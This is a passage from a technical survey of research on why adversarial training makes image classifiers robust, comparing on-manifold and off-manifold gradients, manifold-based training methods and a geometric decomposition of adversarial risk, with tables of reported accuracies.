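This result matches the gradient-splitting argument's prediction that training first removes the sensitivity it can remove without reducing accuracy, and that accuracy falls once it starts to remove the rest. It is the best evidence for that argument in deep networks because on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity change at different stages.

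However, a network can cross the boundary between the first two regimes, becoming more robust off the manifold than on it, while its gradient is still mostly off-manifold. For small random noise of a fixed length, the average squared response is proportional to ‖Pg‖²/d on the manifold and ‖(I − P)g‖²/(D − d) off it. The two are equal when the gradient is only as aligned with the manifold as a random direction would be. With 128 tangent dimensions out of 3,072, a network passes this point once about 4% of its squared gradient lies on the manifold.

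By the same reasoning, the ordinary networks in this experiment should be *less* aligned than chance, but Bordt and colleagues found them slightly more aligned. The noise may have been too large for the small-noise formula. The images also differed, because Bordt and colleagues used autoencoder reconstructions, which lack some fine detail. Either way, measurements of alignment on photographs depend on how researchers estimate the manifold.

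### Comparing gradients with diffusion models

Srinivas and colleagues also wanted to know how close the gradients come to those of the Bayes classifier. Those gradients are unknown for real images, so they used a diffusion model as a substitute. A diffusion model can estimate the score, ∇ₓ log p(x | y), which points in the direction that makes an image a more probable example of class y. If the model denoises x to x̂ at noise level σ, its estimate of the score is (x̂ − x)/σ².

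The link to the Bayes classifier comes from Bayes' rule. The gradient of its log-probability for class i is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j),

which is the score for class i minus a weighted average of the scores for all classes.

The researchers compared gradients with scores using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on the activations of another image network. On CIFAR-10, similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. Similarity also rose with robustness on ImageNet, and on a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet it fell again in excessively robust networks. The researchers did not measure on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity on ImageNet, so the evidence there is less direct.

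The score is an imperfect stand-in because it lies in the tangent space only for images exactly on the manifold. Slightly away from the manifold, it mostly points back towards it, which is an off-manifold direction. Stanczuk and colleagues use this to estimate the manifold's dimension. Bordt and colleagues suggest subtracting the score for images in general, ∇ log p(x), from the score for the class. The component pointing back towards the manifold is roughly the same in both, so it cancels.

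### The data manifold and the signal manifold

A gradient can lie in the tangent space and still be unrelated to the label. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random tangent direction looks structured. Srinivas and colleagues therefore argue that the relevant surface is the signal manifold, which includes only the informative variation in the data.

They separate the signal from the distractor with a mask for each image. The mask keeps as few pixels as possible, as the signal, while ensuring that the pixels it removes, the distractor, are statistically independent of the label. The Bayes classifier's gradient is zero in the distractor pixels because every class has the same score there, and the formula for the gradient subtracts the weighted average of the class scores. The raw score still contains the distractor, which is another reason it differs from the Bayes classifier's gradient.

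This definition doesn't suit every dataset. In a large set of varied photographs, the background often gives some information about the class, so no group of pixels is independent of the label. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a definition based on directions instead of pixels might avoid this problem.

One experiment tested this idea with images that contain an MNIST digit and the letter "A", which appears above or below the digit at random. It measured how much a network's output changed when noise was added to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

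This shows that adversarial training helps a network ignore an irrelevant object. But the letter always has the same shape, so adding noise to it moves the image off both the data manifold and the signal manifold. A sharper test would vary the letter in natural ways, such as by changing its slant or thickness, and check whether the network ignores those changes too.

### Does aligning the gradient make a network robust?

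If alignment causes robustness, a network trained to have aligned gradients should be robust even without training on adversarial examples. Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* that aligning gradients with the main directions of variation in the data improves robustness to gradient-based attacks.

*Persistent Classification* (2024) describes such an experiment in detail, and the improvement is small. The researchers projected MNIST digits onto a linear subspace using 28 principal components, so they knew the manifold exactly. They then trained networks with two hidden layers and added to the loss a multiple of

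‖∇f‖ / ‖P∇f‖,

which is 1 when the gradient lies entirely in the subspace and larger otherwise. For comparison, they trained other networks on adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

Both methods produced more aligned gradients than ordinary training, and the direct penalty aligned them slightly more than adversarial training did. But adversarial training made the networks much more robust. The researchers did not consider the networks trained with the alignment penalty robust to PGD.

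This is strong evidence that alignment is not *sufficient* for robustness. A likely reason is that the penalty depends only on the gradient's direction. To first order, an ℓ2 attack raises the loss by ε times the length of the gradient, however well aligned it is. A network can lower the penalty by enlarging the on-manifold part of its gradient, which doesn't help against attacks. When Melamed and colleagues instead reduced the off-manifold weights, on digits projected in a similar way, attacks had to move the images further.

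The experiment is also one of the few to measure alignment after ℓ∞ training. Bordt et al. and Srinivas et al. trained against ℓ2 attacks. ℓ∞ training can leave a network somewhat sensitive to off-manifold changes because that sensitivity helps it resist the attack, as in the earlier example with two data points, but in this experiment it still improved alignment.

### Robustness from perceptually aligned targets

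Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, got much better results by giving each gradient a specific target. For every training image x and class y, their method rewards high cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the gradient's length, between the gradient of the logit for y and a target direction. They train the network only on unaltered images.

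They tried several targets. The simplest points from x to the same training image of class y for every x. Another points to the average image of the class. The most elaborate is a diffusion model's score for the class minus its score for images in general.

The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. STL is a dataset of 96 × 96 photographs with only 5,000 training images.

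| Dataset and network | Training method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% |
| | Single-image target | 79.46% | 46.63% |
| | Class-average target | 81.41% | 47.25% |
| | Diffusion target | 78.56% | 55.39% |
| | ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.51% | 0.87% |
| | Diffusion target | 85.75% | 61.02% |
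| | ℓ2 adversarial training | 72.81% | 42.99% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 82.60% | 0.00% |
| | Class-average target | 70.66% | 58.90% |
| | Diffusion target | 74.79% | 65.96% |
| | ℓ2 adversarial training | 54.99% | 46.04% |

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the diffusion target reached 91% of adversarial training's robust accuracy but lost more clean accuracy. It did better than adversarial training on the small STL dataset and with a vision transformer, which adversarial training handles poorly when training starts from scratch. Against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, the ResNet-18 trained with the diffusion target kept 23.97% accuracy, compared with 37.59% after ℓ∞ adversarial training.

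Robustness also increased as Ganz and colleagues gave the alignment term more weight. Adding the term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy by 2.24 percentage points under the ℓ∞ attack used in training and by 5.25 points under an ℓ2 attack.

These results show that shaping a network's gradients on clean images can make it robust. They are weaker evidence that the manifold is responsible. Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye and did not measure how much of the gradient is tangent to the manifold, and their simpler targets need not be tangent to it. For example, a straight line from a photograph of a dog to a photograph of a truck passes through blends of the two, which are not natural images.

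The simple targets may work because they make the network smooth. If the gradient of a class's logit points towards the average image of that class from everywhere in pixel space, the logit depends only on the distance to that image. The network then classifies images by their distances to a few fixed points. Such a classifier changes gradually in every direction and does not represent the shape of the data. Real networks follow the targets only approximately, but training with even the single-image target achieved about three quarters of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

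### Alignment with a stronger autoencoder

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies model inversion, a privacy attack that reconstructs typical images of a class, here a person's face, from a trained classifier. Peng, Han and colleagues aligned gradients using the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a very large collection of images. Their training objective directly rewards having a larger fraction of the gradient in the tangent space. They tested it on 64 × 64 photographs of 100 people.

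An ordinary network had an alignment of 0.175, barely above chance. Further training with the new objective raised this to 0.253, then 0.339, then 0.406, while test accuracy fell from 96.53% to 94.92%, 93.75% and 91.80%. Inversion attacks succeeded somewhat more often as alignment rose to 0.339, and less often at 0.406.

The experiment measures how much alignment reduces accuracy, but not how it affects adversarial robustness. If off-manifold sensitivity were useless for classification, removing it should not have reduced accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because the estimated tangent space misses directions that help to identify faces, or because a network can't adjust its on-manifold and off-manifold gradients independently. Training on only about 2,700 images may also have contributed. The training set was small because the method is hard to scale, since the tangent spaces for these images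 alone took up about 30 GB.

### Alignment with the image itself

Another theory holds that robust gradients should point along the input x, regardless of the tangent space. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) call this normal alignment in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, and argue that the manifold hypothesis is unhelpful when data are too sparse to trace out a surface.

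Suppose that near x the gap between the correct logit and a rival is aᵀx + b. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that closes the gap has length

(aᵀx + b)/‖a‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + |b|/‖a‖.

If |b|/‖a‖ is at most λ, the distance is at most ‖x‖ + λ, and the classifier reaches this maximum only when a points along x. Walker and colleagues prove that normal-aligned classifiers are the most robust in this local sense. *DeepDefense* (2025) uses the same kind of alignment in training.

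The limit on b matters a great deal in this theory. Subtracting the average image from every input, a common preprocessing step, changes the direction of x but not the tangent space, so the best direction depends partly on which image counts as zero. In experiments on a subset of MNIST, normal alignment decreased as Walker and colleagues added more altered copies of the training images, so such alignment may matter less for densely sampled data.

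### Measures that do not use the gradient

An input gradient describes a network only very close to an image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* studies a much larger region, made up of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, samples from this region vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure.

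Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, as we would expect from the geometric explanation. But even in the most robust networks, the dimension of these regions was still far higher than that of natural images, which is consistent with the large off-manifold gradients on MNIST32.

The correlation may partly result from the sampling method. Each sample starts as random noise, and the researchers adjust it until the network is confident. A robust network needs a larger adjustment than an ordinary one, whose samples remain almost as varied as the noise. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how easily a network can be fooled, which the dimension is supposed to explain.

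Ismalej and Cloninger, with Gal Mishne, compared 48 small MNIST networks, 45 of them adversarially trained, by measuring how far an attack moves an image's representation in the last hidden layer. They used three single-step attacks and tested each adversarially trained network against the attack it was trained on. The networks trained on what they call the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy, but attacks moved their representations the furthest.

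The reversal arises mostly because the networks were tested against attacks of unequal strength. At the same nominal budget, the ℓ∞ attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points, while the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the full budget, reduced it by 23.2. When all networks faced the same attacks, the two rankings agreed, though the sizes of the improvements still differed. Under the largest fast gradient sign attack, the ℓ∞-trained networks had about a quarter of the accuracy gain of networks trained on that attack, but more than half of the gain in stability. Because the study concerns hidden layers, it doesn't show whether alignment of the input gradient would rank the defences the same way.

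### Language models and other data

Almost all of this evidence comes from images, and most of it from small ones. The images Bordt and colleagues used included chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Walker and colleagues applied normal alignment to tabular data and found that it made recursive feature machines more robust, but this is a different kind of alignment and doesn't test whether gradients follow a tangent space.

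No one appears to have published measurements of how closely a language model's gradients align with a data manifold before and after adversarial training. Text consists of discrete words, so a tangent space makes sense only for the vectors that a network uses to represent them. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that these vectors lie near a manifold, and that moving them onto an estimate of it before classification protects against attacks better than earlier defences. This suggests that off-manifold inputs are part of the problem in text as well, but the defence changes the inputs, so it does not show whether adversarial training aligns a language model's gradients with the manifold.

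## What happens when training uses the data manifold explicitly?

Training a network on perturbations that stay on the data manifold makes it more accurate but leaves it almost as easy to fool as before. This counts against the simplest geometric explanation, that following the shape of the data is enough to make a network robust. The result is consistent with a narrower version, in which robustness depends on how the network behaves off the manifold, because on-manifold training includes no examples there and so leaves that behaviour undetermined.

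### Datasets with known and learned manifolds

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It consists of 28 × 28 images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The program that draws the images is differentiable, so one can calculate how each pixel changes with the six transformation parameters.

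They also used three existing datasets: EMNIST (a larger relative of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST, and CelebA (celebrity photographs, which their networks classified as male or female). Nobody knows the manifolds of these datasets, so the researchers trained a generative autoencoder for each class and used the images its decoder can produce as an approximate manifold.

### Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold at nearly right angles

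Stutz and colleagues first attacked ordinary networks with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, stopping as soon as the predicted label changed. They then looked for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. On FONTS, they searched all transformations of the same letter in the same typeface. The closest point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result.

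Most random directions also leave a low-dimensional manifold at nearly right angles. With six transformation parameters and 784 pixels, a random direction has on average 0.8% of its squared length in the tangent space, which corresponds to an angle of about 85°. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary adversarial examples are off-manifold, but not that attacks point away from the manifold more than random directions do.

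*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence that a network's loss gradient points off the data manifold more than chance would predict. The researchers used synthetic pictures of vehicles that varied with two camera angles, and estimated the manifold's tangent directions from the images without an autoencoder. Projecting the loss gradient onto two tangent directions shrank it by several orders of magnitude. For 128 × 128 colour images, a random vector would shrink by a factor of only about 160. Training had probably already flattened the loss along the manifold, leaving most of the remaining slope outside it. The paper reports this result for only a few images.

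### On-manifold adversarial examples behave like ordinary errors

To find adversarial examples on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues attacked the code instead of the pixels. If z is the code of an image x with label y, and dec is the decoder, the attack looks for

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y),

with η = 0.3. A large enough change to the code could turn a 5 into a genuine 6, and then the network would be right to change its answer. The researchers therefore count an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Using a separate decoder for each class is their practical way of ensuring this.

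On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they changed visible features, such as the thickness of a stroke, the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization". An on-manifold example is an image that could have appeared in the test set, so misclassifying it is an ordinary error that the attacker searched for. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and found that on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as test error fell. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less realistic.

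In one case that illustrates the argument, Mahler and colleagues ran an on-manifold attack on an adversarially trained network and changed its prediction for a luxury SUV to "box truck". The attacked images often had a reflection on the side of the vehicle. Reflections were rare in the training data, and the network commonly made the same mistake on unattacked images that contained them.

The word "essentially" obscures the difference, though, between test error, which is an average over images, and an attack, which searches for the worst image in a neighbourhood. A network could have a low test error and still misclassify at least one plausible variation of almost every image.

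### On-manifold training improves accuracy but not ordinary robustness

If on-manifold adversarial examples are errors on realistic images, training on them should reduce test error. On-manifold adversarial training keeps the min-max form of ordinary adversarial training but moves the attack into the code:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) ].

Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold adversarial training substantially reduced test error on FONTS, especially with few training images. Most of the benefit remained when they replaced the true manifold with a learned one. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, whose manifolds were harder to learn. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they recovered the benefit without a generative model by training on the worst shift, shear, scaling or rotation of each image, which worked better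 than applying the same transformations at random.

None of this made the networks robust to ordinary attacks. Across different amounts of training data, the success rate of PGD hardly changed as test error fell, except in networks that had undergone ordinary adversarial training. On CelebA, the researchers also measured the average size of the perturbation needed to fool the network, and reached the same conclusion. This second measure has no ceiling, whereas the success rate might have been too close to its maximum to show small improvements, because a budget of 0.3 is large for an undefended network.

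The same experiments suggest that ordinary adversarial training needs more data than non-adversarial training. On FONTS, it needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to reach the same clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network having to learn to handle noise-like patterns off the manifold as well as the task itself. In their experiment, adding on-manifold adversarial training to ordinary adversarial training raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

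### Attacking the image and its code together

Handwritten characters and rendered letters have little texture, so the result might not carry over to photographs. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested it on photographs from ten broad classes of ImageNet. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on 69,480 of these photographs. For each photograph, they then searched for the StyleGAN input that produced the most similar image. They used these generated images as their dataset, so every image in it lies exactly on the generator's manifold.

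Some ResNet-50 networks were trained against attacks on the pixels, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and others against attacks on the code, with a budget of 0.02 for each number. Dual manifold adversarial training builds one adversarial example of each kind for every image and adds the two losses. The table gives accuracy on the generated test images. No network was trained on ℓ2 attacks or on the fog attack, which covers an image with artificial fog.

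| Training method | Clean | Pixel attack (ℓ∞) | Code attack | ℓ2 attack | Fog attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 1.70% | 0.03% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 41.98% | 19.76% |
| Code attacks, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% | 2.27% | 11.12% |
| Code attacks, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 5.92% | 22.39% |
| Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 51.36% | 31.78% |

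Training on code attacks raises clean accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points but leaves accuracy under the pixel attack near zero, even though the networks trained on the exact manifold of the test images. Training on pixel attacks provides nearly all of the ℓ∞ robustness but little robustness on the manifold. The 2022 paper *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* likewise concludes that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold ones.

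Training on both pixel and code attacks lowers robust accuracy under the pixel attack by one point, compared with training on pixel attacks alone. When Lin and colleagues used TRADES in place of standard adversarial training, adding code attacks lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 42.57% and raised clean accuracy from 69.88% to 73.17%.

The ℓ2 results are harder to explain this way. An ℓ2 attack on the pixels should also be mostly off-manifold, and training on code attacks alone gives little protection against it. Yet adding code attacks to pixel attacks in training improves accuracy by more than 9 points. Higher clean accuracy can explain about half of this gain. The rest might come from the dual method training on a second adversarial example per image in each step. Or on-manifold training might help against some ordinary attacks once the network is fairly stable off the manifold.

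The table also qualifies the claim that on-manifold robustness is a form of generalisation. Of the two code-trained networks, the one trained on one-step attacks had higher clean accuracy, but the one trained on five-step attacks was more robust on the manifold. Clean accuracy and on-manifold robustness are therefore different properties, although they usually improve together.

Lin and colleagues then tested the networks on the original photographs, which lie slightly off the generator's manifold. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 74.72% to 67.21%, but the network trained on pixel attacks fell only from 73.31% to 71.08%. The network trained on one-step code attacks held up just as well, falling from 80.77% to 79.15%, although this training gave no protection against pixel attacks. Networks can therefore stay accurate despite the natural gap between a photograph and its reconstruction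 while remaining vulnerable to perturbations chosen to fool them.

### Manifold regularisation without an attack

Training can also use the manifold through a direct penalty on the network. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the classical manifold regularisation penalty of Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani, which penalises differences in a model's outputs at linked points in a graph of the data.

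The classical method needs points that are close together, and image datasets have too few. Jin and Rinard estimate that the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 could not densely cover even a 16-dimensional space. They therefore create artificial neighbours by perturbing each image. In the resulting graph, copies of the same image are very close together and different images are far apart. The weight of a link falls off exponentially with squared distance, so they drop the links between different images. For each image x, the penalty becomes

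‖f(x + ρ) − f(x − ρ)‖²,

where every entry of ρ is ε or −ε at random. A second penalty discourages the network's ReLUs from switching on or off between the two perturbed images, which keeps the network close to linear in that region.

A ResNet-18 trained with both penalties reached 69.95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was 40.54% under PGD and 36.90% under AutoAttack. Its PGD accuracy was almost nine tenths that of Mądry and colleagues' larger, adversarially trained network, but its clean accuracy was about 17 points lower. Training took three hours on one GPU, compared with a reported 80 hours for PGD training.

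This looks like a success for manifold regularisation, but very little information about the manifold remains in the method. The links between different images were the part of the graph that recorded the shape of the data, and Jin and Rinard removed them. To see what the remaining penalty does, suppose that f is a single score and is nearly linear around x. Then f(x + ρ) − f(x − ρ) ≈ 2ρ · ∇f. The entries of ρ have independent random signs, so the average of the squared difference is

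4ε²‖∇f‖².

This is the penalty on the squared length of the gradient that Srinivas and colleagues analyse, and it treats all directions alike. If CIFAR-10 has about 30 intrinsic dimensions, only about 1% of each random perturbation's squared length lies on the manifold. (Squaring the difference stops positive and negative changes from cancelling, as they do in ordinary training on random noise.)

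The result therefore supports the claim that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, because a penalty with no attack reproduces much of its effect. It is not evidence that a network needs information about the manifold. The penalty derived from the graph also worked badly alone, giving 34.74% clean and 20.11% robust accuracy, while the penalty on ReLU switching alone gave 90.24% and 24.87%. Most of the robustness seems to need a gradient that is both small and nearly constant around each image, which is consistent with CURE's evidence on curvature.

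### Dividing adversarial risk into on-manifold and off-manifold parts

The experiments so far separate on-manifold attacks from off-manifold ones, but an ordinary perturbation usually combines the two. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, conclude that robustness to each kind separately does not guarantee robustness to both together, unless the off-manifold robustness is perfect.

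They consider a two-class problem with data on a smooth manifold and an ℓ2 budget ε. The adversarial risk is the probability that some perturbation within the budget makes the classifier wrong. For small enough ε, they prove that it is at most the sum of four terms:

- **Standard risk**, the probability of an error on an unaltered point.
- **Normal risk**, the probability that a perturbation of size at most ε, at right angles to the manifold, causes an error.
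- **In-manifold risk**, the probability that some point on the manifold within 2ε causes an error.
- **Nearby-normal risk**, the probability that a point is safe from both kinds of perturbation but lies within 2ε of a manifold point that is vulnerable in the normal direction.

The proof projects an adversarial example onto the manifold. Suppose x′ is within ε of the data point x, and the classifier classifies x correctly but not x′. Let x″ be the point on the manifold closest to x′. Since x is also on the manifold and within ε of x′, the distance from x′ to x″ is at most ε, so x″ is within 2ε of x. If the classifier misclassifies x″, then x has an on-manifold adversarial example. If it classifies x″ correctly, the step from x″ to x′ is a normal perturbation that causes an error, so x is close to a point that is vulnerable in the normal direction. The proof requires ε to be small enough, given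 the manifold's curvature, that every x′ has a unique closest point on the manifold.

The fourth term is necessary, since Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which it accounts for all of the risk. The data lie on a line segment in the plane and all have the same label. The decision boundary runs high above the segment except at many narrow dips, where it comes down to a height of ε/2. Suppose ε = 0.1 and every data point is within 0.08 of the nearest dip. A perturbation that moves 0.08 sideways and 0.05 upwards has length 0.094, which is within the budget of 0.1, so every point has an adversarial example. But only the points directly below a dip are vulnerable to a vertical perturbation, and the dips can be arbitrarily narrow. The standard and in-manifold risks are exactly zero and the normal risk is close to zero, while the adversarial risk is 1.

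Measuring off-manifold sensitivity only at the data points can therefore miss serious vulnerability between them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell similarly object that the balls around the training points leave most of the nearby space uncovered. Real networks may not have this vulnerability, but a low average sensitivity does not rule it out.

If the normal risk is exactly zero, the fourth term is also zero. The adversarial risk is then at most the standard risk plus the in-manifold risk, and Stutz and colleagues argue that reducing the in-manifold risk is part of learning to classify accurately. For this reason, *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022), an earlier version of the work, suggests training only against normal perturbations, which could in principle give robustness without any loss of clean accuracy.

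Zhang and colleagues checked the inequality by estimating the risks for ordinarily trained networks. They could not compute the nearby-normal risk, so they added up the other three terms. The sum exceeded the adversarial risk on Fashion-MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but not on MNIST. They suggest that on MNIST either the missing term is large or their search failed to find the best on-manifold and normal perturbations. The ℓ2 budget of 1.5 may also have been too large for the theorem to apply. The image experiments are therefore weak evidence of how large each source of risk is.

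### Choosing perturbations by their tangent component

Some newer methods keep adversarial training but use the manifold to choose the perturbations. One is tangent direction guided adversarial training (*TART*; Yi, Lai and Li, 2024), which is based on the idea that perturbations pointing far off the manifold distort the decision boundary and reduce clean accuracy.

1. Before training, fit an autoencoder to the data and use its decoder to estimate the tangent space at every training image.
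2. In each batch, build an adversarial example for every image with PGD.
3. Project each perturbation onto the tangent space and measure the length of the result.
4. Train on the adversarial examples in the half of the batch where this length is greater, and on the unaltered images in the other half.

The first test of TART's selection rule used a two-dimensional hemisphere placed in a space of 100 to 400 dimensions, where the tangent space is known exactly. The comparison was training with the reversed rule, which selects the adversarial examples with the smallest tangent components. TART had higher clean accuracy than the reversed rule in every setting and higher robust accuracy in most. With 100 dimensions, four classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, for example, it scored 96.0% clean and 63.0% robust, compared with 91.7% and 55.9%. But with 400 dimensions and budgets of 0.03 or more, the reversed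 rule was more robust in three of four settings. Two of those three differences were about a point or less, but training on off-manifold perturbations may matter more when there are more off-manifold dimensions.

The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. MART and GAIRAT are variants of adversarial training that give more weight to examples that the network misclassifies or that lie close to its decision boundary.

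| Base method | Clean | Clean with TART | Robust | Robust with TART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 81.53% | 83.47% | 35.89% | 36.58% |
| TRADES | 79.47% | 81.60% | 37.80% | 38.26% |
| MART | 79.82% | 82.33% | 34.28% | 35.86% |
| GAIRAT | 81.37% | 83.14% | 36.03% | 36.26% |

TART improved clean accuracy by about 2 percentage points and robust accuracy slightly. Half of each batch consists of unaltered images, which should raise clean accuracy however they are chosen. The CIFAR-10 experiment has no version that chooses this half at random, so it can't show how much the tangent information contributes. Yi and colleagues also found that batches with larger tangent components tended to have lower loss, so the rule may work partly by leaving out the most damaging adversarial examples.

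They also offer a theoretical justification, but it is weak. For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that the risks on clean and adversarial data differ by at most four times the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 1, its maximum, whenever the distributions don't overlap. Adversarial examples that all lie off the manifold don't overlap with data on it, however close they are to it. The bound is then 4, which is uninformative because the risks can't differ by more than 1.

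TART favours perturbations with large tangent components and loses no robustness. This doesn't contradict the idea that adversarial training works by removing off-manifold sensitivity, because even these perturbations are mostly off-manifold. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the angle between a perturbation and the estimated tangent space averaged 74°, at which 92% of the squared length lies off the manifold, and was never below 57°, at which 70% does. TART therefore shows only that training can omit some off-manifold perturbations without losing robustness.

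### A manifold in feature space

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* also steers the attack towards the manifold, but measures the distance to it in the network's internal features instead of in pixels. It deals with long-tailed datasets, in which some classes have far more images than others. Its argument is that an attack on a rare class easily pushes the features into regions with no real data, and that robustness learned there is of little use.

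For each class y, the method trains a small generator G_y that turns random codes into features like those of the class. If φ(x + δ) stands for the features of a perturbed image, the attack then maximises

L(x + δ, y) − λ min over z of ‖φ(x + δ) − G_y(z)‖².

A second component spreads the network's final weight vectors evenly, so that no two classes have vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. The table gives results for a version of the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. The robust figures are for AutoAttack.

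| Training method | Clean | Robust | Robust, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.10% | 25.90% | 12.10% |
| With the manifold penalty | 56.30% | 27.60% | 15.80% |
| With evenly spread weights | 56.50% | 28.60% | 14.90% |
| Full method | 62.30% | 34.60% | 20.00% |

The manifold penalty alone adds 1.7 points of robust accuracy overall and 3.7 on the rare classes. On a similar version of CIFAR-10, the full method reaches 86.20% clean and 55.10% robust accuracy, compared with 83.20% and 45.20% for PGD training. Combining the two components helps much more than the sum of their separate gains. On CIFAR-100, they add 0.2 and 0.4 points of clean accuracy separately but 6.2 together, and the paper does not explain why.

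The generators may also not describe a manifold at all. Training minimizes the average squared distance between G_y(z) and φ(x), with the code z and the image x drawn independently. The best solution returns the average features of the class for every z. If the generators come close to this solution, the penalty keeps the attacked features near the class average. That could help rare classes, but it would have little to do with the shape of the data.

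### What the interventions leave of the geometric explanation

The results contradict the idea that a network becomes robust by learning the manifold well or by having an output that changes slowly along it. Lin and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence, because their networks were trained on worst-case perturbations within an exactly known manifold and still had almost no accuracy under pixel attacks.

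The results support the idea that robustness requires training to constrain the network off the manifold. Pixel attacks and Jin and Rinard's random perturbations both do this without using any information about where the manifold is. Networks built on diffusion models may be another example. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports good robustness from classifiers that use a diffusion model's internal features, without adversarial training during fine-tuning. A diffusion model learns the shape of the data by removing noise from images, so most of its training inputs are off the manifold.

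The causal claim is that robustness improves because off-manifold sensitivity falls. Zhang and colleagues suggest the most direct test, which is to train one network only on perturbations in the normal space and compare it with another trained on unrestricted perturbations. FONTS and Lin and colleagues' generated photographs would suit this test because their tangent spaces can be computed. The claim would have strong support if training on normal perturbations gave the same robustness without reducing clean accuracy. If robustness were much lower, the on-manifold part of ordinary perturbations would have to matter too. None of these studies reports such a comparison on images. The closest experiment is the one Melamed and colleagues ran with smaller initial weights.

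## Does adversarial training move the decision boundary closer to the true one?

Adversarial training does not move the decision boundary closer to the true one when data are unlimited and the boundary can take any shape. Ordinary training would already find the true boundary, and adversarial training would either leave it in place or move it away by an amount that shrinks as the perturbation budget shrinks. Adversarial training can help only when data are limited or when several boundaries fit the data equally well.

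The true boundary is that of the Bayes classifier. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1. A classifier can then be described by the region A of input space that it labels 1, with everything outside A labeled 0. Let ρ₀(x) and ρ₁(x) be the densities of the two classes at x, each multiplied by the probability of that class, so that ρ = ρ₀ + ρ₁ is the density of all the data. The Bayes classifier assigns label 1 wherever ρ₁ exceeds ρ₀, and its boundary is where the two are equal.

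### Adversarial risk is ordinary risk plus a perimeter

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove that for any region A,

adversarial risk of A = ordinary risk of A + ε Per_ε(A).

The ordinary risk is the error rate on unaltered inputs, and the adversarial risk is the error rate under attack. The last term contains a kind of perimeter, which is 1/ε times the sum of two probabilities:

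- the probability that an input belongs to class 0 and lies outside A, but within ε of it;
- the probability that an input belongs to class 1 and lies inside A, but within ε of the outside.

The proof mostly consists of counting errors. A mislabelled input counts as an error in both risks, because the attacker can leave it unchanged. A correctly labelled input becomes an error exactly when the other side of the boundary is less than ε away, and the two strips contain exactly these inputs. If a classifier mislabels 5% of inputs and another 12% are labelled correctly but lie within ε of the boundary, its adversarial risk is 17%.

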